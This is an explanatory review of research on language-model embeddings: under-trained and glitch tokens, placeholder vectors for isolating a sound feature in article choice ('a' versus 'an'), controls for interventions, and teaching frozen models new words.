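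Confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. The number depends heavily on whether the vocabulary fits the training data. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose vocabulary and weights come from the same dataset, had 10 confirmed tokens. OLMo v1.7 uses the same tokenizer but different training data, and had 178 in the main survey. The token "SolidGoldMagikarp", which gave the paper its title, comes from GPT-2's vocabulary. It was a confirmed token in GPT-J, which uses the same vocabulary with different training data, but not in GPT-2.

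Some tokens that should have been unused appeared in the training data. One is "\<mask\>", which some models use to mark a hidden word. Land and Bartolo suspect that it entered the data through code and guides about language models, because many tokenizers convert the text "\<mask\>" into the special token. A name like "mask" or "unused" therefore does not prove that a token is untrained.

Later work has adopted the indicators. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) uses the shortest input vector in a text as a sign that the text contains under-trained tokens. Chizhov and colleagues used the cosine distance to evaluate a new way of building code vocabularies that favors strings found in many different projects. The number of confirmed under-trained tokens fell from 640 with the standard vocabulary to 44 with the new one. The true reduction was probably larger, because the 2% cutoff limited testing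 to 646 candidates per model, which was too few for the standard vocabulary, where nearly every candidate was confirmed.

Vector length is not always a reliable sign that a token is untrained. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches Between a Language Model* (Nakatsuka and Kubo, 2026) points out that OLMo 2 exempts its input embeddings from weight decay. Its unused input vectors therefore don't shrink toward zero. They may still stand out late in training, because the typical size of an entry in the embedding table grew from 0.020 at the start to 0.153 after 300,000 steps. Early in training, comparing lengths can fail completely. Lopardo and colleagues found that after 10,000 steps, the input vectors of the untied OLMo-1B still had lengths of about 0.8 to 1.0 for both rare and common tokens.

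A different approach looks only at the model's behavior. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), the program GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible. This avoids assumptions about where unused vectors lie, but it finds tokens that cause problems, whether or not they were missing from training.

### Glitch tokens

A "glitch token" is a token that makes a model respond in ways that do not fit the input. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested seven models by asking them to repeat a token, spell it and count its characters. They counted a token as a glitch token if a model failed any of these tasks, and found 7,895. In one example, they asked OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome. The tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome", and the model answered correctly.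 When they deleted the space before the name, "TheNitrome" became a single token, and the model wrote about curry dishes.

The model evidently had information about Nitrome, but the single token did not give access to it. Tang, Qi and colleagues tested this explanation on a larger scale in *GlitchPatch* (2026). They left the weights of ten models unchanged and replaced each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string. For example, a model that read "fortawesome" as one token described a game about building forts, but with the replacement tokens it correctly described a library of icons. On average, 85% of the glitch tokens passed all three tests after the replacement. They chose the best replacement for each token by trial, but used different prompts for the final evaluation.

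A strange answer to a glitch token is therefore poor evidence about what a model has learned. If the input vector is almost zero, the model receives hardly any information about which string it was given. If the output vector points away from typical states, the model may read the token correctly but be unable to write it. Asking the model to repeat the token cannot distinguish these two failures. Asking what the token means is a better test, because the model can answer without writing the token.

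Many glitch tokens have also been trained. The three tests flagged 17% of the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 12% of that of Qwen3.8-27B, far more than the share Land and Bartolo typically found. Counting letters can be hard even for a common token, because the model reads it as a single unit. When Tang and colleagues split glitch tokens by removing the merges that produce them, 10% of Llama's normal tokens and 6% of Qwen's began to fail. "Infrastructure" became three tokens because the tokenizer had built it using the glitch token "rastructure". Glitch tokens are still a practical problem, and Tang and colleagues cite reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

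### Choosing a placeholder vector

A tester who needs a vector without meaning can use the stored vector of a reserved token, a vector of zeros, the mean of real embeddings, or a random vector that resembles real embeddings. Each choice relies on an assumption about the model.

Using the stored vector assumes that training left it neutral, which is wrong for tied embeddings. In *One-Shot and Few-Shot Learning of Word Embeddings*, Lampinen and McClelland (2017) describe such a vector as one that the network is "optimized to never produce". Reserved tokens are also a poor way to represent several different things, because their vectors are so similar. Lazić and colleagues trained small transformers on logic puzzles such as "If A then B. A. B?" and then replaced the letters with unused tokens. The standard models failed with even one unused token, often because they wrote a familiar name in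 its place. Models with an added copying mechanism could handle one unused token if training had included enough different names, but they failed when all the names were unused. When the researchers kept all embeddings at their random starting values during training, the models solved puzzles with only unused names, so the stored vectors were at least part of the problem. Kim and Lee avoided this problem by using a reserved token only as a slot and replacing its vector.

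Using a vector of zeros assumes that the model treats zero as the absence of information. This is partly true in a transformer, because the first layer adds information from earlier tokens to the vector, except at the start of a text, where there is no context to add. Some newer architectures, such as Mamba, multiply what they retrieve from earlier text by a factor computed from the current token. If the current vector is zero, this factor is also zero, and no context is added. Liu and colleagues gave Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, which uses Mamba layers, a near-zero vector in the middle of a text. After the first layer, the vector at that position had a length of only 2 × 10⁻³². When they set the factor to its value for the word "the", the length was 0.61.

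An output vector of zeros isn't neutral either, because it always gives a score of 0, which may be higher than the scores of many real tokens. In the example with A, B and U, U has a score of −0.70 when *h* is (2, 1). Replacing its vector with zeros would raise the score to 0 and double its probability relative to A and B. In a tied model, changing a token's input vector makes the same change to its output vector, unless the code keeps the two separate.

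If we use the mean, we assume that the average of all words means nothing in particular. But a simple average gives a rare fragment as much weight as "the", and most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare. The mean also contains whatever all the embeddings have in common. This shared component was large in the models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained with standard Adam, but with their modified version the mean was almost zero. The mean of one class, such as singular nouns, is useful if the placeholder should stand for "some noun", but it isn't blank. The average of the other words in the sentence, which Lampinen and McClelland used as one of the starting points for training a new word's vector, contains even more information about the context.

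A random vector can match real embeddings to different degrees. Nakatsuka and Kubo compared three ways of filling a whole embedding table before retraining it. They either drew every number independently at the right overall size, drew vectors with the same mean and covariance (how the entries vary together) as the real ones, or gave each token another token's old vector. In small networks trained with the same weight-decay settings as OLMo 2, independent numbers led to a loss 0.18 higher than reassigned vectors, on tokens that had already occurred in the text. Matching the mean and covariance removed this disadvantage. In networks with a different weight-decay setting, independent numbers were slightly better than reassigned vectors, so the right degree of matching depends on the training settings.

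These results concern whole tables, but a single placeholder may also carry the meaning of a real word. A reassigned vector is a real embedding, so it keeps the meaning of its old word. A random vector matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings may happen to lie close to a word. For most tests of how a model reads a blank token, the best choice is therefore to draw many matched random vectors and report how much the result varies between them. If zeros and the mean vector lead to the same conclusion, that conclusion is unlikely to depend on any one of these assumptions.

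### Checks before calling a token untrained

Which indicator works depends on whether the embeddings are tied and whether weight decay applied to them, so it helps to check both first. These settings can differ between versions of the same model. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, so its unused input vectors did not shrink, but in v1.7 they were close to zero. Some training code, including that of GPT-NeoX and Pythia, applies weight decay only to weights used in the current step.

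The next check is whether ordinary text can produce the token. Land and Bartolo convert the token to text and back to see whether they get the same token. Liu and colleagues also do this inside eight short phrases, because neighboring characters can change how a tokenizer splits a string. A token that fails this check may still have been in the training data if the tokenizer changed later. In OLMo's vocabulary, more than 200 tokens for combinations of spaces and line breaks can no longer be produced from text, but many of them occurred in training.

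If the training data is public, the tester should count how often the token occurs in it, preferably across the full dataset. Liu and colleagues looked for OLMoE's near-zero tokens in a sample of only about 0.007% of the training run, so a token that occurred 1,000 times in the full run would probably not appear in the sample. The vectors are stronger evidence in this case, because 250 of them had almost exactly the length that weight decay alone predicts. The tester should also check the data from later training stages, because developers may first use a reserved token when they turn a base model into a chatbot.

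Both vectors need checking, since a token can be trained in one role but not the other. The start-of-text marker is a common example, because the model reads it constantly but never has to predict it. The model Jamba never gave this marker a probability above about 10⁻⁸ on Land and Bartolo's prompts, although the marker's vectors showed that it had been part of training. A tester who looked only at the model's output would have wrongly classed it as untrained.

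## How can a placeholder vector isolate the effect of one feature?

A language model that writes "an apple" and "a banana" may be responding to the first sound of each noun, but the two nouns also differ in meaning, spelling and frequency, and the model has read both phrases many times. A placeholder vector removes these differences. The tester replaces the noun's vector with one that belongs to no word, changes only the component that stands for the feature, and measures the output. The result applies to real words only if the component does stand for the feature and the model processes the artificial vector much as it processes a word.

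### Finding a direction for vowel sounds

In their experiment on "a" and "an", Kim and Lee used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1b-it. They first counted how often each token followed "a" or "an" in up to 500,000 English Wikipedia articles. They kept tokens that occurred at least 30 times after "a" or "an" and followed the same one at least 95% of the time. They labeled tokens that usually followed "an" as "vowel sound" and those that usually followed "a" as "consonant sound".

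They then trained a classifier to predict these labels from the embeddings. In English, the first letter usually agrees with the first sound, so a classifier could do well by tracking spelling alone. Kim and Lee therefore trained it only on the roughly 9,000 tokens per model for which letter and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". A classifier that went by the first letter would get every exception wrong. Their classifier got 41 of 41 right for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma.

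The classifier multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight and adds up the products. Dividing the vector of weights by its length gives a direction *d* of length 1. Multiplying an embedding by *d* in the same way gives its component along *d*, which is higher for words that start with a vowel sound.

The labels record which article precedes a word, and nobody checked them against pronunciations. Because the models' embeddings are tied, training also moves the vector of "apple" toward the model's state after "an". The direction *d* may therefore represent "follows 'an'" rather than a sound. The distinction doesn't affect which article the model chooses, but it could matter when someone asks the model about pronunciation.

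### Building words that differ only along *d*

Kim and Lee drew 500 random vectors from a normal distribution with the mean μ and covariance Σ of the real words' embeddings. From each vector *z*, they removed the component along *d* and then added a chosen amount α:

z ~ N(μ, Σ)

z̃ = z − (z · d) d

z(α) = z̃ + α d

In two dimensions, let *d* be (0.6, 0.8) and *z* be (2, 1). The component of *z* along *d* is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and removing it leaves (0.8, −0.6). With α = −1 the artificial word becomes (0.2, −1.4), and with α = 1 it becomes (1.4, 0.2). The two versions differ in both coordinates, but the difference lies entirely along *d*.

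For each of the 500 vectors, Kim and Lee tried 30 values of α from −0.5 to 1.5, where 0 is the average component of consonant words and 1 is the average for vowel words. They replaced a reserved token's vector in the embedding table with each version. They then prompted the model to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", with the reserved token as the noun, and supplied the first English words, "I saw". Chinese has no counterpart to the choice between "a" and "an", so only the artificial vector could indicate which article to write.

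The measure was P(an) − P(a) for the next token, averaged over the 500 vectors. In all three models, it was strongly negative near 0 on the scale and positive near 1. At the consonant average, almost all the vectors made "a" the most probable next token. At the vowel average, most made it "an". Other words were rarely the most probable at either point. The preference for "a" was stronger than that for "an", which Kim and Lee attribute to "a" being much more common in English.

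### How the noun affects an article that comes before it

The model has to generate the article before the noun. To test whether it anticipates the noun, Kim and Lee trained a linear map on ordinary Wikipedia sentences. The map takes the model's internal state just before the article and predicts its state one token later, which the model uses to predict the word after the article. In the late layers, that word was among the map's five most probable tokens in up to about 90% of cases. The map did much worse at randomly chosen positions in the text.

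They then ran the map in reverse to find the direction in the earlier state that corresponds to *d*. When they set the component along this direction to its average value for the other article, the models switched articles in 84–90% of cases at the best layer. The same intervention worked in 86% of cases in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is more than 20 times larger and has untied embeddings. These experiments used real sentences, so they support the result from the artificial words without depending on how a model processes a placeholder.

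Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found similar evidence in Qwen-3 models with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model has to infer "accountant" to know that the next word is "an". The 14-billion-weight model contained features that represent accountants, and setting such features to zero made it worse at predicting "an". Where a model had wrongly predicted "a", multiplying the features by five greatly improved its predictions, while multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights always predicted "a". Kim and Lee's models are nearly as small but did write "an", probably because the Chinese sentence already contained the noun, so they did not have to infer it.

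### Korean, Turkish, Italian and French

Kim and Lee repeated the test in four other languages where a word's sound determines the form of a neighboring word or ending. For each language, they fitted a new direction and drew new artificial words.

| Language | Model | Forms | What determines the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | EXAONE-4.0-1.2B | object particle *eul* or *reul* | whether the noun ends in a consonant |
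| Turkish | Trendyol-LLM-8B-T1 | *-de/-te* or *-da/-ta* ("at", "in") | whether the preceding vowel is front or back |
| Italian | Minerva-7B-instruct | *un* or *uno* ("a") | the sounds at the start of the noun |
| French | Lucie-7B-Instruct | *le/la* or *l'* ("the") | whether the noun starts with a vowel sound |

The models differed in which form they made more probable overall, but in all four languages, changing the component shifted the most probable form as expected. In Korean and Turkish, the ending comes after the noun, so the model processes the placeholder before predicting the ending. In Italian and French, as in English, the form comes before the noun, so the model has to anticipate the noun. Changing the anticipated sound switched the form in 66% of the Italian cases and 75% of the French ones.

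### Asking the model about the sound

Kim and Lee also put the 500 English placeholders into direct questions. They asked each model whether the noun in the phrase "the ..." begins with a vowel sound or, in another version, a consonant sound, and measured P(yes) − P(no). Changing the component along *d* had a much weaker and less consistent effect on the answers than it had on the article in the translation test, and it did not steadily shift the answers toward the correct one.

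This may be because a model learns the two tasks from different text. Every "an hour" in the training data helps it learn to choose articles, but only text about pronunciation, such as a lesson on the silent "h", helps it learn to describe sounds. If *d* really stands for "follows 'an'", there is no particular reason to expect the model to use it when the question is about a sound.

Kim and Lee do not report how the models answer the same questions about real words. If the models cannot say that "apple" begins with a vowel sound, they may be bad at such questions. If they answer correctly for "apple" but not for the placeholder, they may store facts about pronunciation separately for each word. A test with real words would distinguish these explanations. In either case, *d* affects what the models write, but they cannot reliably answer questions about it.

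Testers who want to know how a model writes should therefore measure its writing instead of asking it direct questions about language, as some benchmarks do. A model that answers wrongly may still have the information when it writes, and a correct answer may come from text about pronunciation that the model never uses when choosing between "a" and "an".

### Would a random direction have the same effect?

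If any large enough change to the placeholder could turn "a" into "an", we would learn nothing about vowel sounds from the experiment. The usual control is to move the vector equally far in a random direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) used this control to test a direction that switches the language a model writes in. Moving the internal state of Qwen 3.5-2B along that direction raised the share of Chinese characters in the output from almost nothing to 0.994, while an equally large move in a random direction produced a share of only 0.027. In steering from Chinese to English, the language direction reduced the share from 0.890 to 0.001, while a random direction reduced it only to 0.866.

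Kim and Lee do not report such a control for their artificial words. A random direction would probably have had little effect, because a random move in a space with 3,000 dimensions typically changes the component along *d* by only about 2% of the distance moved. The 500 vectors partly substitute for this control, since they differ randomly in every direction other than *d*. In Llama, two of them typically lie about 1.6 apart, while a real word lies about 1.1 from the average of all words. Even so, almost all of the vectors led to "a" at the consonant average, and most led to "an" at the vowel average. These random differences therefore had much less influence than the component along *d*.

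An explicit control would still be useful, but a single random direction is not enough. *Amnesic Probing* is an early example of the method.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing the directions that encode it from the model's internal vectors and, for comparison, removing the same number of random directions. If the random removal does at least as much damage, the experiment provides no evidence that the model uses the property. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) argues that random directions vary too much for one such comparison to be reliable. In its experiments, keeping only three random directions sometimes matched the full model's accuracy and sometimes fell far below it.

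Random directions can also have a consistent effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered a measure labeled SOCIAL by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. At the lower strength, the direction under test raised the measure by 23.7 points or lowered it by 17.8 relative to the random direction. A comparison with no intervention would have misstated both effects.

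How the tester draws the random direction also matters. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that directions matched to the covariance of real internal vectors changed the model's predictions more than directions drawn uniformly. A uniform direction is therefore too weak a control. A good control for the article test would be the difference between two vectors drawn from N(μ, Σ), with its component along *d* removed and the result scaled to the length of the original move. Repeating the test with many such controls would show how often an equally large change without *d* switches the article.

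### What if the feature has more than one direction?

Removing the component along *d* makes a placeholder neutral only if the embedding contains no other information about the feature. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a network stores the same value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*). A classifier may read only the first number. Setting that number to zero leaves (0, *y*), and a new classifier can still read *y* from the second. In small networks trained on tasks such as tracking the depth of nested brackets, Jiang removed one direction and trained a new classifier on what remained. In 58 of 60 runs, the new classifier's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original classifier's.

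If the embeddings had stored the vowel feature twice, each of the 500 artificial words would have kept a random hint about its first sound, and the test would have underestimated the feature's effect. Kim and Lee checked for this by removing *d* from all the real embeddings and training a new classifier. Its accuracy was 41% for Llama, 38% for Qwen and 52% for Gemma, all below the chance level of 57% to 61% that they estimated by shuffling the labels. Scores can fall below chance because they had fitted *d* on all the training words, including those they later held out to measure accuracy. A small neural network, which can also detect nonlinear patterns, also scored near chance on the exceptions.

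These checks cover only the embeddings, and later layers may well store the feature in several directions. This is less of a problem for a placeholder than for an intervention in the middle of a network, because any copies that later layers make of the placeholder's first sound must come from the vector that the tester controls. If a feature occupies several directions in the embedding itself, the tester would have to remove and vary all of them together.

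### Why the vectors resemble real ones

A network's response to a very unusual vector may reveal little about how it processes words. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily such vectors arise. Suppose that all natural vectors lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from zero. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But the unusual vector may activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, and the network may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

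Kim and Lee reduced this risk by matching their artificial vectors to the mean and covariance of real word embeddings. In Llama, the artificial vectors lay an average of 1.114 from the average word, compared with 1.111 for real words. But they were not close to any particular word. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest real embedding was 0.23, compared with 0.68 for real words. This low similarity is useful because it means the placeholder does not carry the meaning of an existing word. However, it also makes the placeholders unlike real words, which have close neighbors such as other forms of the same word. A normal distribution does not reproduce these clusters.

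Even a close match to natural vectors would not prove that the model used its normal mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the researchers knew exactly which interventions had activated them. They then tried to identify those interventions by their distance from natural vectors. On a task about "he" and "she", the distance to the nearest natural vector scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were below chance because interventions that worked through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural vectors than those that worked normally.

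In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in individual units of later layers. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention on subject–verb agreement. Liu and Chen had optimized the direction used in that intervention to change the model's answer, and they found that such optimization tends to find hidden pathways. Kim and Lee's test is less likely to have this problem because they fitted *d* only to classify embeddings, not to make a model write "an".

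### Tags and spelled words

A tester can also use an invented word instead of an artificial vector, but its spelling may hint at the answer. A word like "wug" consists of familiar tokens, and the model may already know where these usually occur. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba, Oseki and colleagues, 2024) examines how many sentences a model needs to learn the grammar of a new word. To avoid such hints, the researchers added artificial tags such as "wug#124" to the vocabulary as single tokens. They then trained small models from scratch on 675,000 Wikipedia sentences plus a controlled number of sentences containing the tags.

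To measure the effect of spelling, they compared the tags with invented words spelled like English ones. They also tried tags with the normal plural ending attached. The models had to prefer a grammatical sentence, such as "the senators use this ...", over an ungrammatical one, such as "the senators use these ...", with the same singular noun following in both. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent, with a range for the three sets of invented words.

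| Invented word | Training sentences per test item | "themselves" or "itself" | "this" or "these" | "are" or "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 0 | 57.5 | 47.0 | 62.2 |
| Tag with plural ending | 0 | 59.0 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| Spelled word | 0 | 81.2–81.5 | 88.7–91.2 | 85.0–86.7 |
| Tag | 25 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 78.0 |
| Tag with plural ending | 25 | 94.0 | 99.5 | 91.3 |
| Spelled word | 25 | 90.5–92.3 | 87.5–87.7 | 86.5–90.2 |

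With spelled words, the models scored above 80% without having seen any sentence containing them. Adding the plural ending to the tag raised accuracy from 47.0% to 80.5% for "this" and "these", so the ending explains most of the advantage for those words. The ending alone hardly helped with "themselves" and "itself", so most of their advantage must have come from the rest of the spelling. A tester who used only spelled words could easily have mistaken this prior knowledge for fast learning.

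An untrained tag's score depends partly on the random starting values of its vector. For one form of subject–verb agreement, the average over three random starts was 56.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Making the starting values ten times smaller reduced the standard deviation to 1.8 points. Kim and Lee dealt with the same problem by averaging over 500 vectors.

Models can score far above 50% on tags they have never seen. In a test of whether a verb takes an object, models had to prefer a sentence like "some trees wugged the car" over "some trees wugged". They scored about 90% before any exposure to the tags, evidently because they favored the version with an object whatever the verb was. The score before exposure is therefore a better baseline than 50%.

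### When the model needs a meaning as input

Some models cannot process an invented word until the tester supplies a missing part of the input. *Modeling morphology with Linear Discriminative Learning* (Heitmeier, Chuang and Baayen, 2021) describes a model of German nouns that produces a word from its meaning. The model represents a word's form by the short letter or sound sequences it contains, and its meaning by a list of numbers. One table of weights, *F*, converts forms into meanings, and another, *G*, converts meanings into forms. To produce the plural of an invented noun such as "Bral", the model needs the plural's meaning as input, but "Bral" has no meaning.

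Heitmeier and colleagues computed a meaning from the word's own form. They trained *F* on real words and used it to convert the letters of "Bral" into a singular meaning. They then trained *G* on the real words together with the invented singulars. Next, they changed the number from singular to plural:

s(plural) = s(singular) + PLURAL − SINGULAR

The model adds the vector PLURAL to every plural noun and the vector SINGULAR to every singular noun. As in the article test, the researchers changed one feature and kept the rest of the vector fixed. *G* then converted the result into letter sequences, and a separate program assembled these into possible words.

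However, the computed meaning combines the meanings of real words that share letter sequences with "Bral", so the model's answer can reflect the word's resemblance to them. In this simulation, the real words' meanings were random numbers, so the vector for "Bral" contained information about its spelling but not about what a "Bral" might be.

The model's first choice was a plausible plural for 7 of 12 invented nouns, and 5 of those 7 plurals ended in "-en". German speakers had given more varied answers for the same words. Heitmeier and colleagues then switched from three-letter to two-letter sequences and made the vectors for number and case ten times smaller. With these settings, the model's five best candidates included a plural in "-en" for 10 of the 12 nouns, one in "-e" for 8, and one in "-er" for 8. For "Bral", the candidates were "Bralen", "Bral", "Braler", and the implausible "Bralener"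 and "Bralern".

The new results are closer to the speakers' answers, but the researchers changed the settings after seeing that the first results did not fit, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the model than a successful prediction would have been. The difference between the two sets of results also shows how much the outcome can depend on the size of the feature vector relative to the rest of the placeholder. Kim and Lee avoided choosing a single size by testing 30 values of α and using the averages of real words as reference points.

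## What can be learned by teaching a frozen model one new word?

Training can find a placeholder's vector, so a tester doesn't have to set it by hand. The tester adds a new token to a frozen model, gives the model a few sentences that contain it, and adjusts only the new token's vector until the model predicts those sentences well. If the model then responds correctly when the token appears in a different kind of sentence, that suggests the frozen model already connected the two kinds.

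If θ stands for the frozen weights and *e* for the new vector, training looks for the *e* that minimizes:

L(e) = −Σₜ ln P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁; θ, e)

The sum runs over the tokens *xₜ* of the teaching sentences. Back-propagation passes through the whole network, but only *e* changes.

### Early versions of the method

David Rumelhart and Peter Todd used this method in 1993 on a simple network that linked concepts to their properties. According to Lampinen and McClelland, Rumelhart and Todd froze all the weights except those from a new input unit to the first hidden layer. The network generalized appropriately about the new item and kept its earlier knowledge because none of the old weights had changed. The equivalent in Elman's network would be to train only the column for "zog". Rogers and McClelland used the approach in *Semantic Cognition* (2003) to model how people learn concepts.

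Lampinen and McClelland applied it to a network that predicted the next word in English sentences. They chose 100 words that each occurred exactly 20 times in their collection and trained the network without any of those sentences. For each word, they trained the word's vectors on ten of its sentences and tested the network on the other ten. On average, the network predicted the test sentences about as well as one that had seen the first ten from the start of training.

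The network had separate input and output vectors, and most of the improvement came from the output vector. With a single teaching sentence, training only the input vector hardly helped. The network had learned much more about when to write the word than about what usually follows it.

It also learned to write the word too often. In unrelated text, it typically gave a new word about 70 times the probability that the fully trained network did, even though the training included 100 sentences without the word. Comparing a new word with an ordinary one can therefore be misleading. Later studies usually compare two new words that have had the same amount of training.

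### Grammatical categories

Kim and Smolensky (2021), in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, taught two new words at a time to BERT-large, a model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. The model learned each word from one sentence, such as "A ... needs two people" for a noun and "She ... at the group" for a verb. It was then tested on sentences that used the words in different contexts. The noun belongs in "Keep everyone else company by sitting in the ...", and the verb belongs in "The colonel ... us to a hotel". The model was right if it gave the appropriate new word the higher probability.

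The model scored above chance for all six pairs of categories, but it needed an average of 51 passes through the two teaching sentences, whereas a person can often identify a noun after hearing it once. Kim and Smolensky also warned that a good score does not prove that the model has a general category. The model might score well because the new word's vector resembles that of one known word. They proposed checking whether a whole region of vectors works equally well.

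Misra and Kim (2023), in *Abstraction via exemplars?*, ran a check of this kind. They reduced BERT's embeddings to two dimensions, keeping the two directions along which 500 known words per category varied most. During training, the new words' vectors moved toward known words of the same category. Misra and Kim then skipped training and instead picked random points in each category's region, converted them back into full vectors, and used these as new words in Kim and Smolensky's test. The table gives accuracy in percent, where chance is 50.

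| Categories | Vectors trained on one sentence each | Untrained vectors from the category's region |
|---|---|---|
| Noun and verb | 88.1 | 81 |
| Noun and adjective | 83.1 | 80 |
| Verb and adjective | 87.3 | 70 |
| Verb and adverb | 78.7 | 87 |
| Noun and adverb | 67.3 | 89 |
| Adjective and adverb | 71.2 | 93 |

The untrained vectors did better on every pair that included adverbs, so BERT could treat a new word as an adverb. The results in the first column, then, were probably weaker because training on one sentence often failed to find the right region.

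### New nouns and a new verb

Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023), in *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, tested whether a model can carry a new noun from one sentence structure to another. English speakers can say "I sprayed the paint onto the door" or "I sprayed the door with the paint". The researchers taught BERT and two related models the words "thax" for the substance and "gorx" for the surface, using 12 sentences, all in just one of these forms. No sentence contained both new words.

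The test used 78 structures, including questions like "Which thax was the gorx sprayed with?" BERT put the right noun in the right place in 89.2% of cases, DistilBERT in 82.6% and RoBERTa in 81.0%. Accuracy was 4.5 to 9.7 points lower when the two nouns came in the opposite order from the teaching sentences. The learned vector for "thax" resembled those of words for substances, and the one for "gorx" resembled those of words for countable things. The models seem to have succeeded by treating the new nouns like familiar ones.

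Wilson and colleagues then blocked this route with an invented verb, "blork". They chose six nouns as its subjects and six as its objects, and made sure the models had no clear prior preference for any of them in either position. No known verb combines with such an arbitrary set. A person who learned from a video game that players can blork only mushrooms, clocks and starfish would presumably accept "The mushroom was just blorked" immediately.

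When the researchers trained only the verb's vector, the models could not learn the preferences even for the teaching sentences. The researchers therefore trained all the weights, with a penalty for changing the models' predictions on ordinary text. The eight models then scored between 64% and 80% on new active sentences with the same word order. But on passive sentences in which the object noun came first, seven of the eight scored below 50%, with a low of 21.4%. The models tended to keep each noun on the same side of the verb as in training.

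The result for passives doesn't describe a frozen model, since all the weights had changed, so the first failure is more informative about the method. A single vector could make a new noun behave like a known type of noun, but it could not give a verb preferences unlike those of any known verb. All these models are small and old by current standards, so newer ones may well do better.

### A plural learned from pictures

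A model can easily infer from text whether a noun is singular or plural, using "is" or "are", "this" or "these", or an "-s" at the end. The "-s" explained much of the advantage of spelled words in the experiments by Oba and colleagues. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, removed all these clues in the text by using pictures to show whether the noun was singular or plural.

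The researchers used two versions of Qwen3-VL, a language model that also accepts images, with about 2 and 4 billion weights. They added two tokens, written here as [wug] and [wugs], but the model received only their vectors, not their spelling. Both vectors started from random values around the average vector of 28 singular nouns and their plurals, so neither favored singular or plural. Pictures for [wug] showed one imaginary creature, and pictures for [wugs] showed two. Both words appeared in the same captions, such as "Look at the ..." and "I spotted the ... in the picture". Each word had 15 teaching examples, and the researchers repeated the training from 50 random starts.

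The training data for the two words differed only in the pictures, so any consistent difference between their vectors must come from the pictures. The captions contained no verb that agreed with the new word, so the model could not learn from them to write "jumps" after one and "jump" after the other. For comparison, the researchers taught the model the same two words without pictures, in sentences that showed whether the word was singular or plural, such as "The [wugs] were climbing the hill before sunset".

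The picture training probably worked by changing the output vector of [wugs], which moves toward the model's internal state whenever [wugs] is the correct next token. After a picture of two creatures and the words "Look at the", this state probably already favors plural nouns, because the model's original training included captioned images. The vector of [wugs] therefore moves toward the vectors of words like "dogs". Both Qwen models have tied embeddings, so the same vector also determines how the model reads [wugs] as the subject of a new sentence.

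The method might fail in a model with untied embeddings. Training would shape the input vectors only through the words after [wug] or [wugs], which were the same in both sets of captions. The output vectors could still capture which pictures go with which word, but the model would have little basis for choosing a verb after reading either word. Studdiford and Misra leave such models to future work.

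The test consisted of 2,800 pairs of sentences that differed only in the verb, such as "The tiny [wug] jumps" and "The tiny [wug] jump". In three quarters of the pairs, one to three nouns of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. In "The tiny [wug] near the lamps jumps", for example, the plural "lamps" may lead the model to choose "jump". A model that ignored the new word and matched the verb to the nearest noun would get almost all of these pairs wrong.

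Both models scored above 50% with any number of intervening nouns, after learning from either pictures or text. Accuracy fell as the number of intervening nouns rose and was lower than for real nouns. The smaller model's overall accuracy was 74.4% with the main set of pictures, 67.4% with a different creature, and 69.5% with pink blobs on a white background, so the effect did not depend on one set of images.

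The smaller model could also write the words itself. After "Yesterday I fed one [wug]. Today I fed three hungry", it continued with [wugs]. After "I drew a [wug] on the page. Then I drew four more", it ended the sentence. Both examples come from the most successful of the 50 runs.

Next, Studdiford and Misra measured how the vectors had moved. They averaged the embeddings of 500 singular nouns and of their 500 plurals, and took the direction from the plural average to the singular one. With pictures, the vector of [wug] moved by 0.164 along this direction and that of [wugs] by 0.118 the opposite way. With text, they moved by only 0.088 and 0.051. So the vectors moved further toward the appropriate real nouns with pictures, when no sentence revealed whether the word was singular or plural.

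The researchers also tested whether the model used its existing mechanism for subject-verb agreement on the new words. Before adding the words, they used four methods to find parts of the model's internal state that control the verb after real nouns. The most effective method learned a direction in this state. When the researchers replaced a singular sentence's component along that direction with the component from a matching plural sentence, the model shifted from singular to plural verbs. The same interventions generally shifted the verb after the new words too.

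The interventions worked about equally well for words learned from pictures and from text. The estimated difference in log odds was −0.07, with a 95% interval of about −0.36 to 0.22. For comparison, the most effective method had an estimated effect of about 4.3 in simple sentences. But one of the other methods worked less well for words learned from pictures when the experiment was repeated with four more pairs of vectors.

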